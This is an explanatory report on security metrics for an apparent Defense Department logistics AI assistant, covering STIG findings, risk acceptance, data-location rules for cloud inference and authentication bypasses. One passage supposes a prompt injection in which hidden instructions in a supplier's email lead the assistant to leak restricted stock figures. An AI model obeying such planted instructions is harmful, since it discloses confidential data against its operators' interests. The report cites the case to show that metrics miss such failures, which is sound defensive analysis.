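Suppose a scan of the assistant's servers on 2 March reports 12 CAT I results. Three are false positives from a misplaced encryption setting. Seven are the same remote-login failure on seven servers, and one script fixes them all. Another concerns a link to an old depot stock system that cannot use approved encryption. The depot expects to replace that system in June, so the AO accepts the risk until 30 June, provided the link stays inside the government network. The last concerns a database server running an operating system that the vendor no longer supports. The upgrade needs several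 weeks of testing, and nobody has asked the AO to accept the risk in the meantime.

12 results − 3 false positives − 7 fixed − 1 accepted = 1 unaccepted finding

The metric is 1, which breaches the zero threshold, although the team has dealt with 11 of the 12 findings. The table shows the count until July.

| Date | What happens | Open CAT I findings | Accepted | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The scan reports 12 results | 12 | 0 | 12 |
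| 6 March | The reviewer rules out 3 false positives | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 20 March | Administrators fix 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 23 March | The AO accepts the risk of the depot link | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 April | Administrators upgrade the database server | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 July | The acceptance has expired and the old link is still in use | 1 | 0 | 1 |

From 10 April to 30 June the metric is zero, although one CAT I weakness remains in the system. On 1 July it returns to 1 because the risk acceptance has expired, even though the link has not changed. The AO accepted the risk because a replacement was due in June. The replacement is late, and the expiry date is there so that someone has to review the decision.

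The command can then switch off the link, replace the depot system or ask the AO for a new acceptance. If the AO signs a renewal before midnight on 30 June, the metric stays at zero. One renewal may be reasonable, but an AO who signs one every three months for years has in effect made the weakness permanent. A programme can guard against this by limiting the number of renewals or by sending the second one to a more senior official.

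The example counts each rule failed on each machine as a separate finding. If the command instead counted each failed rule once, however many machines failed it, the seven login failures would be one finding and the three false positives another. The scan would then have started with four results instead of 12, but the metric on 23 March would still be 1. Counting by machine shows how widespread a weakness is, but it can make one mistake in a shared template look like a hundred separate failures.

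The command also needs a grace period, because a CAT I finding lasts until someone deals with it, and a new scan or STIG release can create several in a morning. The other two counts in this report are of events, and a command can aim to have none in a year. If the threshold had taken effect at once, the assistant would have been in breach on 2 March, before anyone had checked whether the results were real. If the command had 30 days from the scan to fix or accept each confirmed finding, only the database server would have breached the limit, and only from 1 April.

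### Who may accept a serious weakness

The Department of Defense previously had a rule much closer to a zero threshold than its present one. The *DoD Information Assurance Certification and Accreditation Process (DIACAP)* (2007) governed authorizations from 2007 until 2014. Under it, no system with a CAT I weakness could receive an ATO, and the deciding official, the predecessor of today's AO, could not accept the risk.

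The one exception allowed a system to operate with a CAT I weakness if the affected military commanders judged the system critical to military operations and the mission would fail without it. The commander asked the chief information officer (CIO) of the military service or agency, who then authorized interim operation for up to 180 days at a time. The CIO could not delegate this to anyone more junior, and had to send a signed memorandum with the reasons to the department's senior security officer. The wording was that the CIO "shall authorize" operation on such a request, so it is unclear how free the CIO was to refuse. If staff discovered a CAT I weakness in a system that already had an ATO, they had 30 days to correct it. After that, the system could keep running only under the same exception.

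DIACAP's rules were more lenient for the lower grades. A system with a CAT II weakness could receive an ATO if there was clear evidence that the team could correct or adequately mitigate it within 180 days. For CAT III weaknesses, the designated accrediting authority (DAA), as the official was then called, could accept the risk without a repair date, and the POA&M then carried the status "Risk Accepted by DAA".

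The ban was less strict than it looks because DIACAP's grades reflected a weakness's severity within the whole system. The certifying authority, who judged the test results, considered existing protections before choosing a grade. A CAT I weakness on one server could become a CAT II weakness for the system if the surrounding network protected that server well enough. In the logistics example, the ban might not have applied to the depot link, since the link runs only inside the government network.

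The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework (RMF) for DoD Information Technology (IT)* (2014), amended in 2016, replaced the ban with a test based on risk. The assessor still used STIG results, but combined the severity of each weakness with other factors, including whether a credible attacker existed, what protections were in place and how much damage a successful attack would do. If a "High" or "Very High" risk remained that the team could not immediately correct or mitigate, the AO could issue only an ATO with conditions, and only with written permission from the CIO, who could not delegate the decision. The AO was supposed to review the authorization within six months, and if the risk was still high after a year, the CIO had to give permission again.

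This change let the AO issue an ordinary ATO without asking the CIO when the assessor rated the risk from a CAT I finding as moderate.

The 2022 instruction relaxed the rule further. The CIO still reviews high-risk systems before the ATO and can give directions, but the Department of Defense no longer requires the CIO's permission, only a record of "concurrence or non-concurrence". The instruction contains no provision that a CIO's disagreement stops the ATO. It also omits the six-month review and the yearly renewal. Some of this detail may still be in the department's online Knowledge Service, which holds the instruction's definitions of authorization decisions, but outsiders cannot read that site.

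In exchange, the instruction puts more weight on accountability and consultation. In a November 2020 memorandum, the Department of Defense (2020) had already directed officials to coordinate cybersecurity risk decisions with the forces that defend its networks and with the operational authorities affected. Under the 2022 instruction, for example, a programme that delays repairing a weakness in a fielded system must coordinate the decision with the AO and those forces if the delay would significantly affect the system's ability to survive an attack.

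| Version | Can the system run with an unresolved serious weakness? | The CIO's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Only on an interim basis, if the mission would otherwise fail | Authorizes operation at a commander's request |
| 2014, amended 2016 | Yes, with conditions, if the mission is critical enough | Gives permission, and again after a year |
| 2022 | Yes, if the AO finds the risk acceptable | Records agreement or disagreement before the ATO |

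The 2007 row covers CAT I weaknesses, and the later rows cover "High" and "Very High" risks, so a finding could fall under one rule but not another. If the assessor rates the assistant's overall risk as moderate, the AO can accept the risk of the depot link without consulting the CIO.

If any AO can accept a finding for any period, a zero threshold for unaccepted findings mostly ensures that each open finding has a signed acceptance. A command that wants a stricter check can borrow from the older rules, for instance by requiring the CIO's signature for every CAT I acceptance and having each one expire after six months. The 2022 instruction allows each organisation to add its own guidance of this kind.

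### Weaknesses missing from the record

These signatures have no effect on a weakness that is missing from the POA&M. Under both the 2007 and the 2014 rules, teams had to add any new weakness that an audit or review found in an authorized system.

The department's inspector general found in March 2020 that components were not keeping such records reliably. The audit followed up on weaknesses reported by cyber red teams, which attack the department's own networks to test them. Components had not consistently fixed the weaknesses or entered the unfixed ones in a POA&M.

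The audit shows that staff can know about a weakness that the official list omits, which would make a count based on that list too low. It does not show how many CAT I findings go unrecorded today, because the weaknesses it covered came from simulated attacks rather than STIG scans and the audit predates the 2022 instruction. A command could test its own records by picking 20 results at random from raw scan files and red-team reports and tracing each to a repair, a documented false positive or a signed acceptance. If three of the 20 cannot be traced, there is little reason to trust a zero on the monthly report.

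### Which parts of an AI system the STIGs cover

Most of an AI system is ordinary software, and STIGs cover much of it. Precision Federal's *STIG compliance for LLM containers*, a contractor's guide, counts more than 700 checks for the software that runs a large language model. About 395 concern the operating system, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, and about 100 concern Kubernetes, which manages containers (packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run). According to the guide, automation is essential with that many checks on each release.

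For the logistics assistant, the coverage would look roughly like this:

| Layer | Guidance from DISA |
|---|---|
| Operating system | STIGs for products such as Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Windows Server |
| Containers | The Kubernetes STIG and an SRG for container platforms |
| Database | STIGs for particular products, such as Microsoft's Azure SQL Managed Instance |
| Web server | STIGs for particular products, such as Apache 2.4 |
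| The assistant's own application code | The Application Security and Development STIG |
| The language model | No STIG of its own |

The Department of Defense tells AI teams to apply the relevant STIGs and SRGs before deployment. Its AI guide gives the example of a tool that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office uses to move models into operation. The tool follows STIGs for application development, application services, a proxy that distributes network traffic, and the operating system. All of these concern the software around the model. (The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, as Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports.)

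DISA does not appear to have published a STIG for AI models or AI services by late 2026. The technology areas in its February 2026 guide to STIG Viewer include databases, web servers and mobile devices, but not AI. In December 2025, the certification consultancy Corsec (2025) listed STIG updates for products such as operating systems, network switches and a cloud database. The updates it listed in August 2026 included Windows and Android (Corsec, 2026).

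When a product has no STIG, DISA advises teams in its FAQ to use the STIG for an earlier version or, if no earlier version has one, the most relevant SRG. The software that loads the model and passes it the clerks' questions may well have no STIG. An SRG states requirements in general terms, so the team has to work out the product-specific checks itself. Two commands running identical software could write different checks and report different numbers of CAT I findings.

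New products also have to wait for a STIG. DISA published its first STIG for Windows Server 2025 in January 2026, more than a year after Microsoft released the product, and its schedule for vendors allows more than three months for a first draft alone. AI suppliers may replace a model within that time. DISA stops maintaining the STIGs for some older products. Those STIGs will not cover newly discovered weaknesses, so a count of zero findings against them becomes less informative each year.

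The AI guide relies on other kinds of evidence for the model itself. Teams check that nobody has tampered with the model's files, review its code, examine where its components came from and supply a list of the software it contains. Problems found this way can be as serious as any CAT I finding, but they have no DISA severity grade.

Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden instructions to include restricted stock figures in the reply, and the assistant follows them. Confidential information has leaked directly and immediately, which matches the harm in DISA's definition of CAT I. The metric would still be zero if every server were configured as its STIG requires. To count such failures, a programme has to define them separately, with its own tests and grades.

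## Processing outside the approved region

Every server behind the logistics assistant could pass its STIG checks even if the cloud provider processed some of the clerks' requests in Ireland. A separate rule covers where the data may be, because its location determines which country's courts and police can get access to it.

### What the rule requires

DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) requires commercial cloud providers to keep all data they store or process for the department in facilities under the exclusive legal jurisdiction of the United States. The stated purpose is to prevent "seizure and improper use by non-U.S. persons and government entities". For example, an Irish court could order a data centre in Ireland to hand over a disk, and the department might learn of it only afterwards.

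A data centre in the United States does not always qualify, because jurisdiction must be exclusive and the centre may belong to a company that another country's courts can also compel. DISA therefore requires the command or its contracting officer to check the provider's terms for this. The provider must also list every physical location where the data could be stored and update the list when it adds one.

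There are three exceptions:

- A US base on foreign soil may qualify, depending on the status of forces agreement, which sets out the legal position of US forces in the host country.
- The AO may permit another location, in which case the contracting officer notifies the provider in writing.
- Content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers, may hold non-sensitive data anywhere in the world. A request for sensitive data must go back to a storage facility under US jurisdiction.

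Cloud contracts include the same rule. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*, in force since 1 February 2026, a provider must "maintain" government data within the United States or its outlying areas unless the data is on the department's own premises or the contracting officer has agreed otherwise in writing. "Maintain" fits a stored file better than a two-second computation, but the same clause requires the provider to follow DISA's guide, which also covers processing. A programme therefore has good grounds to count such a computation as a failure if it runs outside the approved region.

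DISA has revised the guide several times since January 2025. The 30 June 2026 release mainly changes the provisions on personnel and facilities, according to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a summary by the security consultancy InfusionPoints.

A programme can also set a tighter boundary than the department's. If the AO has approved only a provider's Virginia region for the assistant, a request that runs in Ohio breaks the programme's rule but not the department's. It makes sense to report the two kinds of breach separately, since the Ohio request exposes nothing to a foreign government.

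### Impact levels

How strictly DISA limits location, and who may work on the systems, depends on the sensitivity of the information. DISA uses four impact levels.

| Level | Information | Location and separation | Provider staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and some non-public information of low sensitivity | DISA assesses nothing beyond FedRAMP | Any nationality |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) and other mission data | Restricted physical location, with strong virtual separation from other customers | US citizens, US nationals and other "US persons", such as permanent residents |
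| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | US jurisdiction, with physical separation from customers outside the federal government | Same as Level 4 |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified work | US citizens only |

The assistant belongs at Level 4 because it handles CUI. If a content delivery network cached a public tyre catalogue in Frankfurt, that would not count as an out-of-region processing event, but caching a depot's stock figures there would. The command can count these events correctly only if it knows which of its files are sensitive.

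### The path of one request

Imagine that a clerk in Texas asks the assistant how many truck tyres a depot in Kansas holds, and that the approved region is in Virginia. The data can leave that region at any of these steps:

1. The application receives the question and writes it to a log. If the log goes to a monitoring service in another region, the question goes with it.
2. The application searches a retrieval index, a searchable copy of the supply records. If a team built the index with a service elsewhere, the whole database left the region before the clerk typed anything.
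3. A content filter checks the question. The filter may run in a different place from the model.
4. The application combines the question with the records it found and sends both to the model. The provider may run the model wherever it has spare capacity.
5. If the Virginia region fails, an automatic failover sends requests to a standby site, perhaps one that somebody chose years earlier.
6. The model returns an answer. The provider may keep the question, the records and the answer for a while to check for abuse.
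7. Overnight, a backup job copies the logs, the index and the database.
8. A week later, a support engineer investigates a slow reply and opens the log.

The text sent to the model includes stock records along with the harmless question, and some of the logs and backups contain stock records too. If the assistant's supplier runs its service on another company's cloud, that company's settings also matter. DISA requires providers to disclose such subcontracted services.

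### Routing to spare capacity

Providers increasingly spread inference, which means running a model to produce an answer, across regions to cope with surges in demand. Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents how Bedrock, its service for running AI models, does this in AWS's commercial regions. The options in a government cloud may differ, but a programme would need to ask any provider about the same settings.

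A customer who wants this routing picks an inference profile, a named list of regions where the service may send a request. As AWS explains, a geographic profile keeps processing within an area such as the United States or the European Union, while a global profile can use any supported commercial region. The global option costs about 10% less. A developer who wants to save money could switch to it by changing the prefix "us" to "global" in the model's identifier, and that one edit could send CUI abroad.

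AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* gives an example in which a request made in Virginia can run in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. That satisfies the department's location rule but not a programme's rule that allows only Virginia. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, the list of destinations in a geographic profile never changes, but a global profile can gain destinations as the company adds regions, so a review of the global list may become out of date within months.

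Requests can be routed to a region even if the customer never enabled it in its account. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* warns that a rule denying each forbidden region by name doesn't block global routing either. When the service checks permission to use the global model, it sets the requested region to "unspecified", which matches none of the forbidden names. A rule that denies any request whose region isn't on an approved list blocks global routing, unless the rule includes an exception for it. AWS also publishes a rule that specifically blocks global profiles.

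A command can't use a US profile while blocking Ohio and Oregon, because the request fails if the account's rules block any destination on the profile's list. To keep processing in Virginia, the command has to call the model there directly, if it is available, and give up the spare capacity in the other regions.

Teams also need to check where the content filter runs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports cross-region inference* (2025) announced an optional setting that lets the filter use computing capacity in other regions. If a team restricts only the model to the approved region, the filter may still send every question outside it.

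A copy of a request can remain in a region long after processing ends. For some models, AWS keeps inputs and outputs for up to 30 days in the region where the request ran, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A request processed in Ireland for two seconds could leave a copy there for a month. Customers can set their account to zero retention, and AWS then refuses any request to a model that requires retention. The similar-looking setting "store=false" is weaker. AWS notes that, under this setting, data from some models may still be kept for safety review, and the customer can't retrieve it.

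### Requests, records and incidents

DISA's location rule does not specify what to count. Suppose a developer switches the assistant to a global profile on Monday and a colleague reverses the change on Wednesday. In between, 600 requests run abroad, each carrying five stock records. This could be counted as one incident, 600 requests or 3,000 copies of records.

The counts of incidents, records and requests all breach a zero threshold, so the command has to respond whichever unit it uses, but the unit affects how useful the count is afterwards. An incident count doesn't distinguish a three-day error from a three-minute one, and someone has to decide whether two related mistakes are one incident or two. A record count comes closer to measuring the harm, but it requires the contents of every prompt. Requests are the easiest to count automatically.

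For most programmes, the best unit to count is probably one request or, for data that moves without a request, one copying job. Programmes can then note how many records each event involved and which mistake caused it. If the provider keeps a copy, the event should stay open until someone confirms that the copy is gone, but each day the copy remains should not count as a new event.

Some of these events also trigger reporting duties. A data spill occurs when classified information or CUI reaches a system that isn't authorized to hold it, and DISA requires both the command and the provider to report a spill immediately. The 600 requests would almost certainly count as a spill, but a request that runs in Ohio might not if the provider's authorization covers the servers there. The contract clause separately requires the provider to report cyber incidents, a term that includes potential harm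 to information, so the command doesn't have to prove that anyone abroad read the records.

DISA's main remedy for a spill is cryptographic erasure. If the data is encrypted and the command controls the key, deleting the key makes every copy unreadable, wherever it is stored. This works well for the command's own backups but less well for prompts that a provider keeps for abuse detection, because the provider may hold the keys to those prompts. AWS plans to offer customer-held keys for this data, but only to customers in a particular programme.

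### Evidence from the logs

AWS logs calls to its services in CloudTrail. When a request uses cross-region routing, its log entry includes the field "additionalEventData.inferenceRegion", which gives the region where the model ran. The entry stays in the region where the request began, so the command can check every destination from there.

To see how this becomes a count, take a day with 50,000 requests from Virginia:

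| Where the model ran | Requests | Breaks a Virginia-only rule? | Breaks the department's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 41,000 | No | No |
| Ohio | 8,997 | Yes | No |
| Ireland | 3 | Yes | Yes |

The count is 9,000 under the programme's rule and 3 under the department's, assuming that every request carried protected data.

A ready-made search can give a third answer. Splunk, which makes software for analysing logs, publishes a query that flags requests whose starting region differs from the region where the model ran. The query is meant to find misuse and excludes requests with fewer than 2,000 input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). It would therefore miss short questions sent to Ireland but flag thousands of long ones sent to Ohio. A programme that adopts the query for its metric has to remove the minimum length and compare each destination with the programme's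 approved list.

The log has other gaps. It contains details of each call but not the prompt, according to AWS's guidance for Switzerland and Austria, so an entry shows that a request left the region but not whether it contained CUI. The command can match the entry with the application's own prompt log, provided that log has stayed in the region. By default the customer can look back only 90 days, which is too short for a threshold that covers a year. Some applications also reach the models through a second address. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, those calls appear under a different event source, so a monitor that watches only the usual source would miss them.

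Even a complete inference log covers only part of the path. The other exits need their own evidence:

| Way out of the region | What to check |
|---|---|
| Model routing and failover | The region in which each request ran |
| Content filter | The filter's routing setting |
| Retrieval index, logs and backups | The region of every storage location, and the destination of every copying job |
| Abuse monitoring | The retention setting, and the region in which each request ran |
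| Support staff | A record of each session, with the person's identity and location |

Storage is the hardest of these to verify. Cloud providers create and move copies automatically, and DISA acknowledges that this makes their physical locations "difficult or impossible to ascertain". The command may have to rely on the provider's list of possible locations, so its count may miss some copies.

### Blocked attempts and completed events

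A blocked attempt is one that a control stops before protected data reaches an unapproved place. If an account rule in Virginia refuses a request to use a global profile, no data has left the approved region and the count stays at zero. The count should rise if a server in Ireland receives the prompt and then rejects it, even if the user sees the same error message, because the data was in Ireland at least briefly.

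Counting blocked attempts as failures would punish the team with the better controls and give it a reason to stop logging refusals, but the attempts are still worth reporting separately. A single refusal may be a developer's typing error, while four hundred in a night suggest a faulty program or someone testing the boundary. If one rule stopped all of them, the command depends heavily on that rule.

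Requests with no recorded location need a third category. If a log entry is missing or its region field is blank, the command should list the request as unresolved, because counting it as compliant would treat missing evidence as proof of compliance.

### Encrypted traffic, foreign viewers and overseas bases

An encrypted request from Texas to Virginia may pass through a router in Canada, since internet traffic doesn't always take the shortest path. DISA's rule concerns data that a provider stores or processes, and the router does neither in any useful sense because it forwards data it cannot read. The programme can reasonably leave the request out of the count, as long as nothing along the route decrypts it. If a security device in Toronto decrypts the request to inspect it, that is processing, and the programme should count it.

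An encrypted backup in Frankfurt breaks the rule even if nobody in Germany has the key, because DISA makes no general exception for encrypted files. The backup discloses nothing at first, but the encryption may weaken over the years, and keys sometimes leak. The programme should count the backup as a violation but can plan a milder response than it would for readable data.

When a foreign administrator views data on a server in the United States, both a location rule and a personnel rule may apply. If the administrator is in Dublin, the records appear on a laptop there, so protected data has reached an unapproved place and this counts as a location event. A foreign administrator in Virginia breaks DISA's personnel rule at Level 4, but the data hasn't left the approved region. An American engineer who opens the records while on holiday in Spain meets the personnel rule but causes a location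 event.

Processing on a server on a US base in Germany does not count as an event if the agreement with Germany provides the necessary legal protection and the AO has included the server in the assistant's authorization boundary. A commercial data centre across the road from the base is not exempt just because it is nearby. Leased space can count as the department's premises only if department personnel directly control it under the department's security policies.

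The AO's permission must come before any processing outside the approved region. The AO can remove an open CAT I finding from the count by accepting it, but an out-of-region processing event is already over and cannot be removed that way. If the AO signs permission on Thursday, Friday's processing in Germany can be acceptable, but Wednesday's still counts.

### Digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica disclosed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's computer systems. According to MeriTalk, the engineers had no direct access and submitted code through US citizens with security clearances, known as "digital escorts". Many escorts lacked the expertise to judge what they were entering. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something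 malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he had helped develop the concept, replied that audit logs and other safeguards could reveal problems.

A count of out-of-region events could have stayed at zero throughout, because an engineer in China could direct changes to servers in the United States without any file leaving the United States. Yet DISA's location rule exists partly to prevent improper use by foreign persons.

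The personnel rule did not clearly prohibit the arrangement either. DISA's January 2025 guide bars foreign persons from accessing systems that hold CUI, but someone who dictates commands to an escort is arguably not accessing them. The Office of Senator Cotton (2025) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the arrangement "technically" met the citizenship requirement. Officials who relied on Microsoft's paperwork could not have weighed the risk, because the security plan ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China.

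The department responded within weeks. Hegseth wrote in July that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access its systems. Microsoft said the same month that it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work, and Hegseth announced the end of the practice in August. The Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems* reports that the department sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, required an outside audit at no cost to taxpayers, and began investigating whether the programme had harmed the code in its cloud systems. The department also ordered every software vendor to identify and end any Chinese involvement in those systems.

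The written rules that followed in September 2025 were narrower than Hegseth's July statement. ProPublica reported that they banned personnel based in China but allowed foreign workers from "non-adversarial countries" under escorts who were technically qualified in the system. Providers also had to log the identities and countries of origin of the escort and the escorted person, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

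The June 2026 release of the guide appears to go further. According to InfusionPoints, an escort is now enough only for physical access by people such as cleaners and delivery staff, and anyone who can connect to a system electronically must meet the personnel requirements. InfusionPoints supports the aim but wants the change phased in, because providers depend on the government to complete the background investigations.

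To detect an arrangement like Microsoft's, a programme also needs to count the sessions in which an ineligible person viewed the system or directed changes to it. The logging rules of September 2025 make this possible because they require the provider to record the person being escorted.

### Which generative AI services may receive the data

The Department of War's software instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (September 2026), sets its limits by service instead of by country. Paragraph 3.6.b allows non-public information to go only into generative AI services that the department has approved and that reside on its own systems.

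The information covered includes code, configuration scripts, schematics and documentation. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers a supply clerk who pastes a shipment notice into a public chatbot. "Non-public DoW information" is broad enough to include the notice, but the paragraph is in a part of the instruction about AI in software development, and that part's introduction refers to software work. A command could resolve this by applying the rule to all its staff. If the notice contains CUI, the chatbot would need the right cloud authorization either way.

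A service can satisfy one boundary and break the other. Giving non-public code to an unapproved chatbot violates paragraph 3.6.b even if the chatbot runs entirely in Virginia and the data stays in the United States. An approved assistant that routes the same code to Ireland breaks the location rule. A command that combines these violations in one count can't tell from the total whether to change a routing setting or retrain a programmer.

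The violation also occurs at a different point. Because the paragraph forbids entering the information, a programmer who submits code to an unapproved chatbot has broken the rule even if the chatbot refuses to answer. The attempt is blocked if a filter on the department's network stops the text before it leaves.

For the department's proprietary software, approval brings further conditions. The supplier must guarantee by contract that it will not share or use government data and prompts to train public or outside models, and designated officials must be able to audit how staff use the service. A programme should check the supplier's guarantee against the provider's settings. Bedrock, for example, offers some models only in a mode that allows AWS to share customers' data with the models' makers.

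Parts of the department can request exceptions to the instruction. A command that sets a zero threshold for violations of paragraph 3.6.b therefore needs a current list of its exceptions, or it will count permitted uses as failures.

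## Authentication bypasses

An authentication bypass occurs when someone reaches a protected function without proving their identity. If someone could open the assistant without logging in and ask for the supply records, keeping those records in Virginia would do little to protect them. Several other login problems look similar but need different repairs, so a programme has to separate them before it can count bypasses.

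### What counts as a bypass

Suppose the assistant is meant to demand a smart card and a PIN before it shows any stock records.

| Event | What it is | Bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger enters the wrong PIN and the assistant refuses | Failed login | No |
| A thief logs in with a clerk's card and PIN | Stolen but valid credential | No |
| A clerk logs in properly and can open records meant only for managers | Authorization error | No |
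| A stranger follows a direct link to the search page and sees stock records without using a card | Authentication bypass | Yes |

A thief with a stolen card may do more damage than a stranger who uses a link to bypass authentication. But the command can stop the thief by cancelling the card, while stopping the stranger requires repairing the software.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses that helps with this sorting. The entry *CWE-306* covers missing authentication, where a product does not check identity for a function that needs a check or uses a lot of resources. The entry *Authentication Bypass Using an Alternate Path or Channel* covers a product that requires authentication but has another path that does not, like the direct link in the table. Both belong to a broader class, improper authentication, which also includes a login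 that accepts a forged certificate.

MITRE lists authorization errors separately from authentication errors, with one entry for products that never check whether a user may do something and another for products that check incorrectly. The DoD also separates the two subjects. Its *Identity Authentication for Information Systems* sets the rules for proving identity, and a separate instruction covers access management (DoD, 2024).

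A programme needs to list its protected functions and the proof of identity each one requires. Without this list, a scanner may report a public help page as a bypass because the page has no login.

The list also counts a login as a bypass when the system accepts weaker proof of identity than it should. If the assistant is supposed to require a certificate but people can still log in through an old local account with a password, each of those logins is a bypass, even when the password is correct. An emergency account that the AO has approved is an exception, provided staff use it only for its approved purpose.

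Copied session tokens are harder to classify. After a login, the server usually gives the browser a token, a string that replaces the card until the session ends. Anyone who copies the token can act as the clerk, and this normally counts as a stolen credential. But if the system was supposed to accept the token only from the clerk's own computer and accepted it from another, a required check failed and the programme should count a bypass.

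### How people prove who they are

Most of the department's staff log in with a Common Access Card. The card holds a private key (a secret number) and a certificate, issued by an authority that vouches that the matching public key belongs to a named person. This arrangement is called public key infrastructure (PKI).

At login, the server sends the card a random number. The clerk enters a PIN, the card signs the number with the private key, and the server uses the certificate to check the signature. The server also checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate and has not revoked it. The private key never leaves the card, so a fake login page cannot collect it.

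The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, cites a 2006 DISA finding that the card and its certificates had reduced network intrusions by 46%. That figure is now twenty years old. The group adds that in many places where people cannot easily use the card, the fallback is an older kind of multifactor login that a fake page can intercept. (Multifactor authentication requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a card and a PIN.)

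A login without a card is not necessarily a bypass, because Department policy allows some alternatives. A DoD memorandum describes approved PKI as the "principal and preferred" way to authenticate people but notes that policy also permits approved methods that don't use PKI. *Pentagon Issues New Guidance on Alternative Login Methods for DOW Systems* (Smith, 2025) reports that staff may use other methods when the card is impractical or infeasible. According to Federal News Network's *DoD memo’s use cases clarify mission impact of new policies on PKI* (2026), the primary proof is now the PKI credential itself rather than the plastic card, so another device can hold it.

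The department also wants applications to share one identity service instead of each running its own login. Mitchell (2026) reports in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* that DISA has until September 2027 to provide such a service for systems up to the Secret level. In its request to suppliers, DISA says the existing service has fragmented directories, "severe latency" in the link between the military services' login systems, and older access rules that cannot account for changes in a user's attributes. A shared service gives a programme one place to look for login records, but a flaw in it could expose every application that relies on it.

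### Which login rules have the highest grade

Several DISA authentication rules have the highest severity grade. Three are in DISA's *General Application (GAPP) Security Requirements Guide* (2026), whose version number, V1R0.1, suggests an early draft. The website STIG Viewer, which is separate from DISA's checklist program, lists another, *The application must not contain embedded authentication data* (2024). DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025) covers the customer's side of a cloud service.

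| Requirement | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Use an approved department-wide identity service | General application guide | High |
| Use multifactor authentication | General application guide | High |
| Remove local accounts once multifactor login works | General application guide | High |
| Keep passwords and other authentication data out of the application's code | Application STIG | High |
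| Give accounts on the cloud management portal only the access they need | Cloud guide | High |
| Use the department's PKI to identify users of the cloud service | Cloud guide | Medium |
| Manage the identities of people, devices and software through identity providers | General application guide | Medium |

Under the first rule, the reviewer can reduce the finding to CAT III if the site already uses a central login server and has documented its plan to move to an approved service. At such a site, a written plan can remove the finding from the CAT I count without a repair or a risk acceptance.

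The grades also suggest that the CAT I count is a better guide to logins by people than by software. The first rule covers programs that act on behalf of users, but the broader rule on managing software identities is graded only medium.

A bypass is an event, so it should be counted separately from a failed rule, which is a weakness. A forgotten local account is a CAT I finding even if nobody ever uses it. If someone then uses it to get in without a certificate, the command should record one finding and one bypass. A bypass can also occur without a finding. Reviewers check for multifactor login by examining documents and settings, so an application could pass while an unprotected page elsewhere lets anyone in.

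### How software proves what it is

A clerk's question passes through several programs. The application calls a search service, the search service queries the database, and the application then calls the model. Nobody is there to insert a card at each step, so each program needs a service identity of its own. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The search service asks an identity service for a credential.
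2. The identity service checks which program is asking and which machine it runs on.
3. It issues a signed token that names the search service, allows it to read the stock database and expires after ten minutes.
4. The database checks the signature, the permission and the expiry time before it answers.

Engineers can build this from existing standards such as SPIFFE, for giving running programs identities that other programs can verify, and OAuth 2.0, for granting limited access through tokens.

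Many teams use a static API key instead, a fixed string that a program sends with every request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about AI agents, warns that such a key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. Teams often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A static key that an attacker finds in a month-old log probably still works, whereas a ten-minute token would have expired. Even a short-lived token can be misused before it expires, unless the system ties it to a key that only the rightful program holds.

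If the programme's list accepts an API key as sufficient proof, a request made with a copied key is the use of a stolen credential, not a bypass. If the list requires a verified service identity, every request that gets through with only a key is a bypass, including those from the command's own programs.

The rules are less settled for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions. The Department of Defense's AI guide tells organisations to limit which service accounts can reach a system and what each may do, but refers them to existing orders for the details. In a NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked the public, "What constitutes a strong authentication for an AI agent?" The draft's proposed project would exclude assistants that only look up documents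 and answer questions. The logistics assistant would be covered once it could act, for example by ordering tyres.

NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, summarises the replies on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still asks for comments there. In its response to a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, wrote that current practice often violates basic security principles. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity. Until one exists, each programme has to decide for itself what an agent must prove.

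### Where an AI system adds ways in

A model endpoint is the network address at which a model receives requests. The assistant's application may check every clerk's certificate but then pass the question to an endpoint that accepts requests from anyone. MITRE describes this pattern: developers protect the main channel but leave a second one open because they assume only their own software will use it. If the endpoint reaches only the model, which holds none of the depot's records, a stranger could do little except waste computing time. If the endpoint also searches the records, it would disclose them. Both cases fit MITRE's definition of missing authentication, since running a large model uses significant resources.

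Administrative consoles are more dangerous because they let people change the system. An AI team may have separate consoles for replacing models, editing the agent's workflow and managing the searchable index. Teams often set these up for an experiment on a closed network and later move them to the cloud, where that network no longer protects them.

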